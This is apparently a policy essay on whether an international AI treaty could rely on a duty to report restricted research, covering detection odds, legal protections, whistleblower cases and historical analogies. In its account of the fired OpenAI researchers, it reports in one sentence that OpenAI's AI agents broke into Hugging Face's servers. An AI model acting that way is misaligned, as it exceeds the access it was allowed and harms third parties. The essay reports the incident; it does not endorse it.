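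In 2017, even a conscientious colleague with a duty to report would have seen the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, as a small team's improvement to translation software. The eight researchers who developed it tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) notes that they used a single machine with eight chips. By his figures, the eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computing power needed for training by a factor of about seven.

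Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, raise a similar problem, that developers may not know an AI system is dangerous until people have used it. They studied 30 well-known whistleblowers in government and industry, and at least 90 per cent of them had understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. The sample leaves out everyone who stayed silent, so it cannot show that this understanding led people to report. But very few of the 30 came forward knowing only a fragment of what was happening, which is all that many AI staff would know.

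One remedy is to let researchers ask what is restricted. The draft agreement has a research division answer these questions and requires each country to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. Beri and Baker want an advice service that would tell potential whistleblowers whether they have reasonable grounds to believe a violation has occurred. These services would help the honest researcher with the X-ray model, but they would also collect descriptions of promising discoveries in one place, making them an attractive target for spies.

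A better remedy for large organisations is to ask employees whether a statement is true, and leave its legal meaning to the inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe a procedure in which the company could put its official declarations about an employee's project on a computer in a guarded room. The employee would read them while a representative of the company and one of the inspectorate kept watch, without being able to see the screen. An engineer does not have to understand the treaty to know that a project declared as weather forecasting was really training a language model. People can recognise a lie about their own work far more reliably than they can predict where an experiment will lead. The method would not work against secret teams, because they make no declarations.

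### How many people would know?

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, which is roughly how many people a duty to report might need to cover. The detection formula requires a different figure, the number of people who would know about any one violation.

Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, independently of the others. Nobody has measured this for AI researchers, so the figure is only an illustration. The chance of at least one report is then about 63 per cent if 1,000 people know and about 5 per cent if 50 know.

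Developers' published credits give a rough idea of how many people work on a model. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors listed for three well-known models. The table shows the chance of a report if everyone in each group had known about a violation.

| AI model | Core contributors | Chance of a report | All listed contributors | Chance of a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85 | 8% | 287 | 25% |
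| Llama 3 | 222 | 20% | 529 | 41% |
| Gemini | 712 | 51% | 1,254 | 71% |

The companies defined "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out many people who built or maintained the data centres. But a government running a secret project would tell as few of its staff as possible.

Confirmed abuse cases doubled in number after Western Australia introduced its reporting law, which gives some basis for guessing what a legal duty would add. If a treaty duty doubled p, each person's chance of reporting, to 0.002, the chance of a report would rise from 63 to about 86 per cent for the group of 1,000, but only from 5 to about 10 per cent for the group of 50. The duty would help most with large projects, which are also the easiest to find with satellites and chip records.

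Restricted experiments might involve far fewer than 50 people. Barnett examined 36 improvements in training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. Developers could have made about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, according to the draft agreement, which would let anyone keep up to 16 without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight chips in the world. If a team is as small as the one that invented the transformer, the chance of a report at p = 0.001 is less than 1 per cent.

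The 8-chip figure is less reliable than it looks. Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which left out failed attempts and much of the later testing on larger models. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation was also roughly doubling each year, and would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028 if that trend continued. The trend might well stop under a treaty, because researchers with less computing power would look for ideas that need less of it to test.

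A discovery made on eight chips also has limited use until someone trains a large model with it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and more people. Scher expects it might try to use a monitored data centre, where inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method in the code. A report is more likely at this stage, but by then the inventors can already send the method to anyone.

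The treaty could also leave behind researchers who are less willing to talk. Scher guesses that making restricted research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That would be a great success for the treaty, but those who carried on would either be working on a government's orders or be willing to break the law for their beliefs. Either group would probably have a lower p than the researchers who had left.

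AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, could reduce the number of people a project needs. The leading AI companies are already trying to automate their own engineers' and researchers' work. Scher notes that people remain important in this work, but expects this to change substantially within the next several years. If agents let 100 people do the work of 1,000, the chance of a report falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. Data centres would still need managers and maintenance staff, but a technician who replaces broken chips cannot see what the agents are researching.

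The agents themselves might report violations. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train them to refuse to help with a violation and to try to expose it. Somebody could remove this training, but that person would be another human who knew about the violation. The technology may be a long way off. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take "1–100? years" to develop and verify AI systems that refuse to help break treaties.

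### What a clause would have to settle

Drafters must first decide whom the duty would bind. Rotblat wanted it to apply to every citizen, but the draft agreement's estimates suggest this would be hard for AI. The leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, roughly 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, about a million work for the most important chip companies, and tens of millions may know the basics of AI. An inspectorate could train 5,000 people, or even 70,000, and then fairly expect them to know the rules.

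A narrow duty would not cover the electrician who wires a secret data centre or the accountant who handles its payments. The clause could give them a protected right to report, and put the duty on people who design, train or manage AI systems above a certain size. The duty should depend on the work a person does, wherever they do it, because a secret laboratory will not appear on any register of employers.

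Next, the clause has to define what someone must know before the duty applies. If it requires certainty, people can avoid the duty by not asking questions. If suspicion is enough, nervous researchers will report every unusual experiment they hear about, and inspectors will have to read it all. A short list of facts would work better than either:

- a large training run that inspectors have not approved
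- more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building
- a false declaration to the inspectorate
- an order to hide results or mislabel experiments.

Anyone bound by the duty who knew one of these facts would have to report it, even if they couldn't show that the research was restricted. Suspicions about anything else would fall under the right to report. The duty could miss a small team working quietly on eight chips, because the team might never do anything on the list. Violators could also read the list and learn what to hide from their staff.

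The clause would also need to allow for rule changes. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body can immediately change which research is restricted in an emergency, and the change lasts 30 days unless the executive council extends it. An experiment could therefore become illegal overnight. The duty to report newly banned work should start only after researchers have had a reasonable time to learn of the change.

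A duty to report also raises the question of whom to tell. Half of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported the problem inside their own organisation, although at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it. An internal report can quickly clear up a misunderstanding, but it can also alert a guilty employer, who may then delete the evidence. Reporting to a national agency has the same drawback if the government is the violator. The clause could accept an internal or national report for an accidental discovery, but require people to go straight to the inspectorate about anything that looks deliberate.

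A duty to report could force the people who know most to incriminate themselves, as it could with a hidden bomb. Between 20 and 33 per cent of the whistleblowers in the sample had taken part in the wrongdoing, and the share would probably be much higher in an AI team of eight. Exempting participants would lose the best witnesses, but requiring them to report and promising that prosecutors will not use their reports against them would let some guilty people go free.

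The second option is better for a treaty meant mainly to stop the work, perhaps with an exception for whoever ordered it. The researcher with the X-ray model needs the promise most. The draft agreement would have each country both collect reports of accidental discoveries and punish restricted research. Researchers won't report a discovery if doing so might count as a confession.

Confidentiality protects researchers who report violations, but it conflicts with the demands of the two leading powers. The draft agreement allows the technical body to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but also requires it to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Read literally, the second rule means that a report from an engineer in Shanghai about a secret Chinese project would reach the Chinese government, and a report from an engineer in San Francisco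 about a secret American project would reach the American government.

Removing names would not be enough, since the details in a report on a small project can reveal who wrote it. The inspectorate would need the power to keep a report secret from the accused government, at least until inspectors arrived. The United States and China might refuse to join on those terms, because the draft gives them full access so that each can check the other's compliance for itself.

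Confidentiality also covers what a report may contain. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspectorate and the inspected side agree on the limits in advance. An employee could describe a violation and say where to look, but could not send copies of models, data or code. This makes it harder for a company to treat a whistleblower as a thief, but it also leaves inspectors with less evidence for telling a true report from an invented one.

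If reporting is a duty rather than a right, someone who reports anonymously may later need to prove that they obeyed the law. The inspectorate could give each person a code that matches their report, but a written code is dangerous to keep in a country where the police search homes. A phrase the person can memorise would be safer.

Finally, the clause has to set a penalty for failing to report. A prison sentence would show that governments took the duty seriously, and would give researchers a stronger excuse to offer their colleagues. But it could also discourage people who hesitate from ever reporting, because an engineer who missed a one-month deadline would have to admit to a crime to report at all. At least 67 per cent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, so up to a third may have taken longer.

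The clause could follow the Model Convention and cancel the penalty for anyone who reports before the inspectorate learns of the violation another way. It could also limit the punishment for silence to losing the right to work on large AI systems, and reserve prison for employers and officials who block or punish a report.

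## Could a reporting duty work in open societies?

An engineer in San Francisco or Paris who discovers restricted research has advantages that Vil Mirzayanov lacked in Moscow. The courts are independent, newspapers can print the story, and some laws already protect people who report dangerous AI work. But legislators did not write these laws with a treaty in mind, and the AI company staff who have spoken out since 2024 have had mixed experiences.

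### What the law protects

Three sets of rules matter most. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that train the largest AI models. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member countries to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. The United States has no federal equivalent, but six senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month, two of its sponsors offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

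| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and some relatives | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of the law; for some employees, catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Breaches of federal law, security lapses, and failures to deal with serious dangers |
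| Whom they may tell | The company, the state attorney general or a federal authority | The company, national authorities, EU bodies and sometimes the press | The company, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Duty on individuals to report | No | No | No |

SB 53 is narrower than it first appears. Any employee may report that a company has broken the law, for example by making false statements about safety. But only "covered employees", whose jobs involve the risk of serious incidents, may report a danger that breaks no law. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, notes that the term could cover a large part of the staff or only the safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The danger must also be that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only certain kinds of incident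 count. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a danger to even one person.

Contractors often test AI models for dangerous abilities, but SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments weakened the safeguards critics had wanted, and a California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes.

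SB 53 would also not cover many treaty violations. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that amount. A start-up that secretly used 10^25 operations would break their agreement, but SB 53 would not protect its staff if it had never started to train a larger model. California's older whistleblower law would still protect them if Congress had written the treaty's limits into American law.

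EU law has a different gap. The AI Act mostly leaves out research on models that have not reached the market, along with military and national security uses. A secret experiment could violate a treaty without breaking the AI Act, so the EU would need a new law before the Directive protected someone who reported it.

None of these rules clearly protects a report to an international inspectorate. FindLaw's text of SB 53 lists only the attorney general, federal authorities and a state hotline as recipients outside the company. The Senate bill refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying whose, and an engineer would take a big risk by assuming that an American judge would read that to include an agency in Vienna. The bill also protects only a "lawful act", so it would not cover handing over information that secrecy or export laws forbid people to share.

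The EU comes closest to what a treaty would need. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions. An engineer in Paris who reports a breach of the AI Act through the channel is telling a body outside the French government, and French law has to protect her. Governments accepted this arrangement after they had given EU institutions the power to enforce EU law. A colleague in San Francisco could use the same channel, but might have no protection if an American employer fired him for it.

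California and the EU put reporting duties on companies instead of individuals. Under California's SB 53, a company must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An employee who reasonably believes that the company has not done so may report the failure. This lets employees report a simple fact without having to work out how many people the incident might have killed.

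Duties on individuals exist in other parts of the law. In Britain, anyone who has information that could help prevent a terrorist attack must tell the police, and can go to prison for up to ten years for staying silent without a reasonable excuse. Courts jailed friends and relatives of the men who tried to bomb London in July 2005, partly for breaking this law. American federal law makes it a crime to conceal someone else's felony, but judges have long required an active step to hide it, so silence alone is not enough. If Congress made restricted research a felony, a manager who falsified records to hide it could be charged under this law, but a junior engineer who only stayed silent could not.

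### Contracts, secrets and shares

Confidentiality agreements are the easiest obstacle to remove, because legislators can declare them unenforceable against protected reports. SB 53 does this for covered employees, and the Senate bill would prevent people from signing away the rights it gives them. A treaty could require every member to do the same. But companies could still write intimidating contracts, and an engineer may not know which clauses a court would ignore.

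Trade secrets are harder to deal with because a useful report may have to describe some. Since 2016, American law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. That protection does not cover disclosures to an international inspector. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. Ding was not a whistleblower, but a company could make a similar accusation against an engineer who sent technical files to an inspectorate with Chinese staff. Congress could extend the 2016 protection to cover reports to the inspectorate, and the limits that Baker and colleagues propose on a report's contents would make the accusation harder to sustain.

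Export controls create a similar problem. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even within the United States, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. Explaining how a secret chip design works might reveal controlled technology, but reporting the number and location of hidden chips probably would not. Few engineers could tell which disclosures are controlled, so the government would need to issue a general licence for reports to the inspectorate.

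If governments took over frontier AI work, they could classify it, and most existing protections would be of little use. SB 53 excludes risks from lawful federal activity, and the EU Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place. Staff of American intelligence agencies can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees, but giving the same information to a foreign body could be a crime under the Espionage Act.

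If a reporting duty exempted classified work, a government could avoid the duty by classifying a laboratory. Governments are unlikely to let their staff discuss secret research freely with foreigners, but they might permit a very short report giving a site's address, the approximate number of chips there and the fact that the site was undeclared. That would be enough to send inspectors, and it would reveal little about how the research was done.

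People may stay quiet to protect their money and careers even when the law is on their side. Staff at AI companies hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, and if the company is private, they can often sell only when it arranges a sale. An employer could therefore hurt a former employee by excluding them from a sale. Few companies do frontier research, so someone who loses one job may have trouble finding another. A foreign engineer on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after being fired to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

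The official penalties for retaliation are tiny by comparison. LawAI notes that California can fine an employer only $10,000 for each violation of its whistleblower protections. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so even the smallest takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes.

Lawsuits are a stronger threat. Under SB 53, if a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. The Senate bill would give successful claimants their jobs back and twice their lost pay. Neither remedy is quick, and double pay for a few months may be worth much less than the shares the employee gave up.

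### What AI company staff have done since 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to promise never to criticise it. He refused, though he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its exit agreements, and that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. Later that year, other whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from talking to regulators.

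In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, and to let staff go public if no such process existed. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A treaty would fix part of this problem by making restricted research illegal.

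Other people raised concerns inside their companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and he later said the company had cited a safety document he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that his security warnings were the reason. In January 2026 it fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues point out, almost nobody outside the company can prove whether such a dismissal was retaliation, and the remaining staff may decide for themselves whether it was.

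The disclosure with the largest audience came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his letter on X received more than 100 million views within days, and that three senators with very different views on AI then backed the same legislation. New York's city council asked him to testify the next month, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

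Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their case is the most relevant to a treaty because it involved an outside group with a role somewhat like an inspector's. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had asked the evaluation group METR to investigate. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said he was fired over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

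*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by three people who support AI whistleblowers, gives more of the researchers' side. Balesni said he was told that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she accidentally opened an executive's email after a computer error gave her access to it, and reported this within minutes. Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

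OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, if staff can talk to inspectors only under their employer's own information policy, the employer can decide afterwards that they said too much. SB 53 also does not protect reports to private organisations such as METR. A treaty would need to specify what staff may tell inspectors and stop company policy from overriding it.

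These cases show that some AI staff will risk money and careers to warn people. They are weaker evidence of whether staff would report a hidden violation. Kokotajlo and Coxon mostly warned about where the whole industry was heading, which required no secret evidence, and they had already decided to leave. No one in these cases is known to have reported to an international body. As with secret weapons work, any confidential reports are missing from the public record.

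Better figures may come from SB 53, which requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals of covered employees' reports every year from 2027. There appears to be no published survey of whether AI company staff would report a forbidden project to an international office, the question in Evan's 1958 poll. An anonymous poll would be cheap, but the answers would need to be discounted as heavily as those in Evan's.

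### Should the law require reports or only protect them?

A reporting duty would give an engineer an excuse to offer her colleagues. It would also strengthen her case against an employer who accused her of mishandling information, because the law would have required her to hand it over. The duty would not have helped the safety executive, whose employer gave a reason unrelated to her warnings.

A duty to report would also give the manager of a secret project more employees to worry about. If employees have only a protected right to report, few will be brave enough to use it. A duty could lead cautious employees to report too, because their lawyers would tell them that staying silent is a crime. The manager would have broken the same law by not reporting the project, and prosecutors could offer leniency to whoever reported it first.

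The trouble starts when people are unsure whether they have seen a violation. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a probability q that an experiment is illegal. If it is, there is a probability r that the authorities will later discover it and learn that she knew. The penalty for silence is F and the cost to her of reporting is C, both in dollars. If she considers only her own interests, she will report when

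q × r × F > C

Suppose reporting would cost her $2 million in shares, as Kokotajlo feared, and r is 10 per cent. Even if she is certain that the experiment is illegal, the penalty for staying silent would have to be as bad for her as losing more than $20 million to make reporting the better choice. No ordinary fine is that large, so a duty without strong protection would do little to make well-paid staff report.

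Now suppose that protection cuts the cost of reporting to $1,000 in time and awkwardness, and that the penalty is $100,000. With r still at 10 per cent, she should report anything with more than a one in ten chance of being illegal. Up to nine in ten of her most doubtful reports would be wrong. A heavy penalty would therefore produce the most defensive reports where protection is best.

American banks already have a similar duty. They must report suspicious transactions or face penalties, so many send in doubtful cases to be safe. The US Treasury received about 4.6 million of these reports in fiscal 2023. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, the typical participating bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4 per cent of its reports. The banks have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful, and some reports may have been useful without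 any follow-up. Even so, an inspectorate with a few hundred staff could not read millions of reports from citizens.

A duty could also make people more guarded. AI safety work depends on researchers admitting mistakes and discussing half-formed worries. If every listener might be legally required to report what they heard, people would put less in writing and invite fewer colleagues to meetings. Fewer people might then know about a real violation, making a report less likely.

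Aviation instead gives people a protected right to report uncertain problems. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. NASA now receives around 100,000 voluntary reports a year. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, so a similar scheme for AI would suit a researcher who accidentally discovered a restricted method better than one who hid a data centre.

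These drawbacks are another reason to limit the duty to a short list of plain facts and to keep the penalty light for junior staff who fail to report, so that they have less reason to send in every rumour.

### When staff think the treaty is wrong

Many AI researchers might think a ban on their work was a serious mistake. Some would believe that it delayed medical treatments, others that it favoured a rival country or rested on exaggerated fears. A duty to report would require them to help enforce a rule they opposed, against colleagues they admired.

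Some people would comply anyway, like the Americans in Evan's poll who talked about obeying the law. People often obey laws they dislike, especially when an elected government passed them and the public can still change them.

A reporting duty could still work if many people disagreed with the treaty. Suppose 200 people know about a secret project, of whom 180 reject the treaty and would never report. If each of the other 20 independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is still about 64 per cent. But a project leader would try to choose staff who also reject the treaty. If only two supporters of the treaty joined the project, the chance would fall to about 10 per cent. Open argument about the treaty would make this selection easier, because people would already have made their views known.

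An open society could respond by protecting researchers who argue for repeal, helping those who refuse to work under the restrictions move to other fields, and giving scientists a formal way to challenge particular limits. Publishing inspection results from other countries would also make it harder to claim, without evidence, that everyone else was cheating. These measures would be better than punishing criticism of the treaty, which wouldn't solve the problem. Punishment would teach staff to hide their opinions and make it look as if the ban's supporters could not defend it.

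Other staff might think the treaty too weak. Someone as worried as Coxon could see research the treaty allows as reckless and report it as a violation, or go to the press when inspectors found nothing wrong. Inspectors would have to reject these reports without treating the senders as liars, since the same people might be the first to notice a real breach.

A new president might also denounce the treaty while the country still belonged to it, and an engineer who had obeyed the duty to report a year earlier could face a hostile justice department. The country might then withdraw. National law should therefore protect past reports permanently, whatever happens to the treaty.

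## Could a reporting duty work in closed societies?

An engineer in San Francisco who reports restricted research risks her job and her shares, but an engineer in Shanghai would be relying on a law from a government that controls the courts, the newspapers and the police, and may have ordered the research. Supporters of inspection by the people saw this problem from the start but disagreed about how serious it was.

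### The argument about Soviet citizens

Melman was pessimistic about closed societies. Where a government regularly uses terror, he wrote, "no ideology possesses independent force", so the government could keep an arms programme secret even if most people resented it. The Soviet Union had no independent trade unions and had trained its people in secrecy for decades. He concluded that inspection there would have to rely almost entirely on the inspectorate's own staff. He hoped, though, that inspectors who lived in the country and kept inviting people to help might slowly make helping safer.

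Ithiel de Sola Pool, writing in Daedalus, thought that "in the absence of vigorous terror" Soviet citizens would be at least as likely to cooperate as people in a free country. He had in mind the Russians who pushed unsigned notes into visitors' hands and called the government "they". They loved their country but not the officials who ran it, and they had no foreigner they could talk to in confidence. The Kremlin could keep inspectors away from the public only through measures so harsh that they would prove to people their government did not trust them.

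Portnoy quotes a 1963 article by Bowen, who expected the more idealistic research scientists to be "weak links" in any large secret project, unless the state had frightened them enough or had picked them for their fanatical patriotism. Portnoy cites Bowen and Pool for the view that autocracy would produce many more reporters than the West. Pool did not go that far, and Portnoy passes over Bowen's exceptions, even though a competent secret police does frighten scientists and select them for loyalty. Portnoy also hoped to build on the Soviet tradition of volunteer patrols and neighbourhood courts, but these had taught people to report each other to the state.

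The Soviet biological weapons agency, Biopreparat, offers a rough test. Some 30,000 people worked for it at its peak. In its first 16 years or so, the only insider publicly known to have described it to the West in detail was Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes and defected in 1989 during a trip to France. That is about one person in 30,000. At that rate, a secret project of 500 people would have less than a 2 per cent chance of exposure. The rate among people who understood the work was certainly higher, because many staff did not know its purpose. Others may also have secretly talked to foreign governments. And the staff had no inspectorate to write to and no promise of asylum.

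### What was Khrushchev's promise worth?

On 26 September 1960 the industrialist Cyrus Eaton gave a lunch in New York for the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. A guest, Dr Hill, pointed out that violators could hide in the remote regions of large countries, and asked what Khrushchev thought of letting the population report suspected violations to an international agency. Portnoy quotes the *New York Times* version of Khrushchev's answer, that he was "ready to undersign such a proposal at any time."

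The official Soviet text is vaguer. In it, Khrushchev welcomes everything Hill had said and offers to put his name to it. Hill had begun by praising the Soviet disarmament proposals, so Khrushchev could later have claimed that he was agreeing with the praise.

Either version committed him to very little, because he had just told the same audience that agreement on complete disarmament had to come first and that control would then be easy to settle. FAS's *Arms Control Debate Highlights UN General Assembly* (1960) reports that he shouted much the same offer at the British prime minister across the UN General Assembly, saying he would accept "any form of controls" if the West accepted his disarmament plan.

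Soviet negotiators offered much less when controls might start soon. In the nuclear test ban talks, they had offered three inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the United States had suggested 20. That September, FAS reported, Soviet delegates to the IAEA also accused the Americans of wanting to pry into other countries' reactors.

The following May, Khrushchev told the American ambassador that control posts for a test ban would be "merely spying organizations", according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24*. He repeated that he would accept any controls under general disarmament. Control posts consist mostly of instruments, and a leader who considered even those to be spying was unlikely to let millions of citizens write to foreigners about his army.

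Khrushchev may have softened a little by July 1961. According to a summary of the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, he stressed disarmament in stages, with verification to match each one. But that September his negotiators were willing to let inspectors watch weapons being scrapped but refused to let them check how many were left. That refusal covered hidden weapons, the main thing citizens might report.

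Leo Szilard took the promise more seriously than anyone else. He discussed it with Khrushchev on 5 October 1960 and with others in Moscow that December. He wrote in his 1961 paper that he was convinced the Soviet government would seriously consider creating conditions in which Americans could rely on Soviet citizens to report. He was less sure that it could create them, even if it wanted to.

Szilard had written a speech for an American president that blamed hidden bombs on over-zealous subordinates. He thought it might puzzle Soviet listeners, who would find it hard to believe that any agency would act against the government's orders. They might reasonably suspect a trap. A 1962 memorandum filed with Szilard's Olin Mathieson Chemical Corporation (1960) letters shows that he wanted Soviet scientists to join a private study of disarmament, and expected them to talk frankly as long as Moscow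 told them to.

That kind of candour helps an honest government prove its honesty, but it is no use against a cheating government, which would give different instructions. Portnoy thought the only accurate way to learn how governments would respond to the scheme was to propose it to them. There is no sign that any Western government tested Khrushchev's sincerity by proposing it to him as a treaty clause.

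### Iraq, before and after Rotblat

Rotblat accepted the general view that citizen reporting would probably fail in a dictatorship, but thought it would be more likely to work under a treaty that most countries had joined. He argued that if Saddam Hussein's Iraq refused to join, other states would infer that it wanted nuclear weapons and would impose sanctions and strict import controls. If it joined, it would have to write the duty to report into its law and let the inspectorate open offices in the country. A few genuine reports would then be enough to start an investigation.

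This argument is stronger on sanctions than on the offices, because the offices would work only if Iraqis dared to walk into them. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited regularly during the 1980s, yet none of the thousands of people in its secret nuclear programme is known to have approached them. The treaty gave these people no duty to report, no office to go to and no protection, so Iraq's case is weak evidence against Rotblat's full scheme. It does show that the presence of inspectors is not enough to make people report.

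Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had run much of the weapons effort. He told UN inspectors about it only in August 1995, after fleeing to Jordan. Six months later he accepted a promise of pardon and went home, where gunmen killed him within days.

The UN Security Council came close to testing Rotblat's idea in November 2002. It gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without officials present, and to take them and their families abroad for the interviews. By 7 March 2003 the inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews, and 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors, told the council that it was difficult to free people from undue influence inside Iraq. The inspectors had not interviewed anyone abroad when the American-led invasion began two weeks later.

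After the invasion, American search teams found no stocks of the weapons these scientists were suspected of hiding. The 28 who had not agreed to talk alone were presumably afraid of what Saddam might suspect, whether or not they had anything to reveal. If most of a laboratory's staff refused to meet inspectors privately, it would be suspicious in an open society, but in a closed one it mainly shows that people are frightened.

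### China's own duty to report

China is the closed society that matters most for an AI treaty, because its companies build the strongest models outside the United States. Its Counter-Espionage Law, which legislators broadened in 2023, already requires anyone who discovers spying to report it promptly to the state security authorities.

The rest of the system resembles Clark and Sohn's proposal. China has a national hotline, and people can report anonymously. Under rules the Ministry of State Security issued in 2022, informants can receive up to 10,000 yuan for a useful report and more than 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) for an exceptional one, and can ask for protection for themselves and their close relatives. Beijing's city government had already offered up to 500,000 yuan in 2017. But the duty and these supporting measures all serve the state that people would be asked to report under a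 treaty.

A researcher who wrote to an inspectorate could break several laws. Supplying state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, or life imprisonment or death in the gravest cases. The state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology. It also protects "work secrets", unclassified information that could do harm if it got out. In a disputed case, the government's own secrecy officials decide whether the information was secret.

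The detection formula also gives the chance that the police will learn of a researcher's contact with foreigners. Suppose three colleagues notice the contact, and each has a 20 per cent chance of obeying the law and reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 49 per cent. A treaty could require China to exempt reports to the inspectorate from these laws, and its legislature could pass the exemption in a day. It would be harder to persuade researchers that the police and courts, which answer to the Communist Party, would respect the exemption if the Party had ordered the secret project.

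Leaving China before reporting is also becoming harder. People with access to state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and this can continue for a time after they change jobs. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information* reported that some staff at the AI company DeepSeek had been required to hand in their passports. The government may mainly want to stop foreign companies and spies from learning China's methods. But Pasechnik and Kamel both talked only after crossing a border, so these limits would also reduce reporting.

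A Chinese researcher has no official route to an international body, because no AI inspectorate exists and China has not accepted any of the procedures that let individuals complain to the UN's human rights committees. Anyone can write to the UN's independent human rights experts, but doing so can be dangerous. Cao Shunli campaigned for citizens to have a say in China's report to the UN. In September 2013, police detained her at Beijing airport while she was on her way to a human rights training course in Geneva. She became gravely ill in custody and died the following March.

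### Li Wenliang's warning

On 30 December 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven people from a local market had an illness like SARS and were in isolation at his hospital. He only wanted them to warn their families. Screenshots showing his name spread within hours, and on 3 January the police made him sign a statement saying he had made false comments and disturbed public order. He caught the new coronavirus from a patient and died on 7 February.

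News of the outbreak left China quickly anyway. Copies of the city health commission's urgent notices to hospitals appeared online on the evening of Li's message, and WHO staff learned of the outbreak the next day from public sources. So a closed society may fail to keep a secret that hundreds of doctors and officials share, especially before anyone senior has told them to keep quiet. The reprimand still did damage, because state television reported that police had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours, and other doctors now knew they could be punished for giving a warning.

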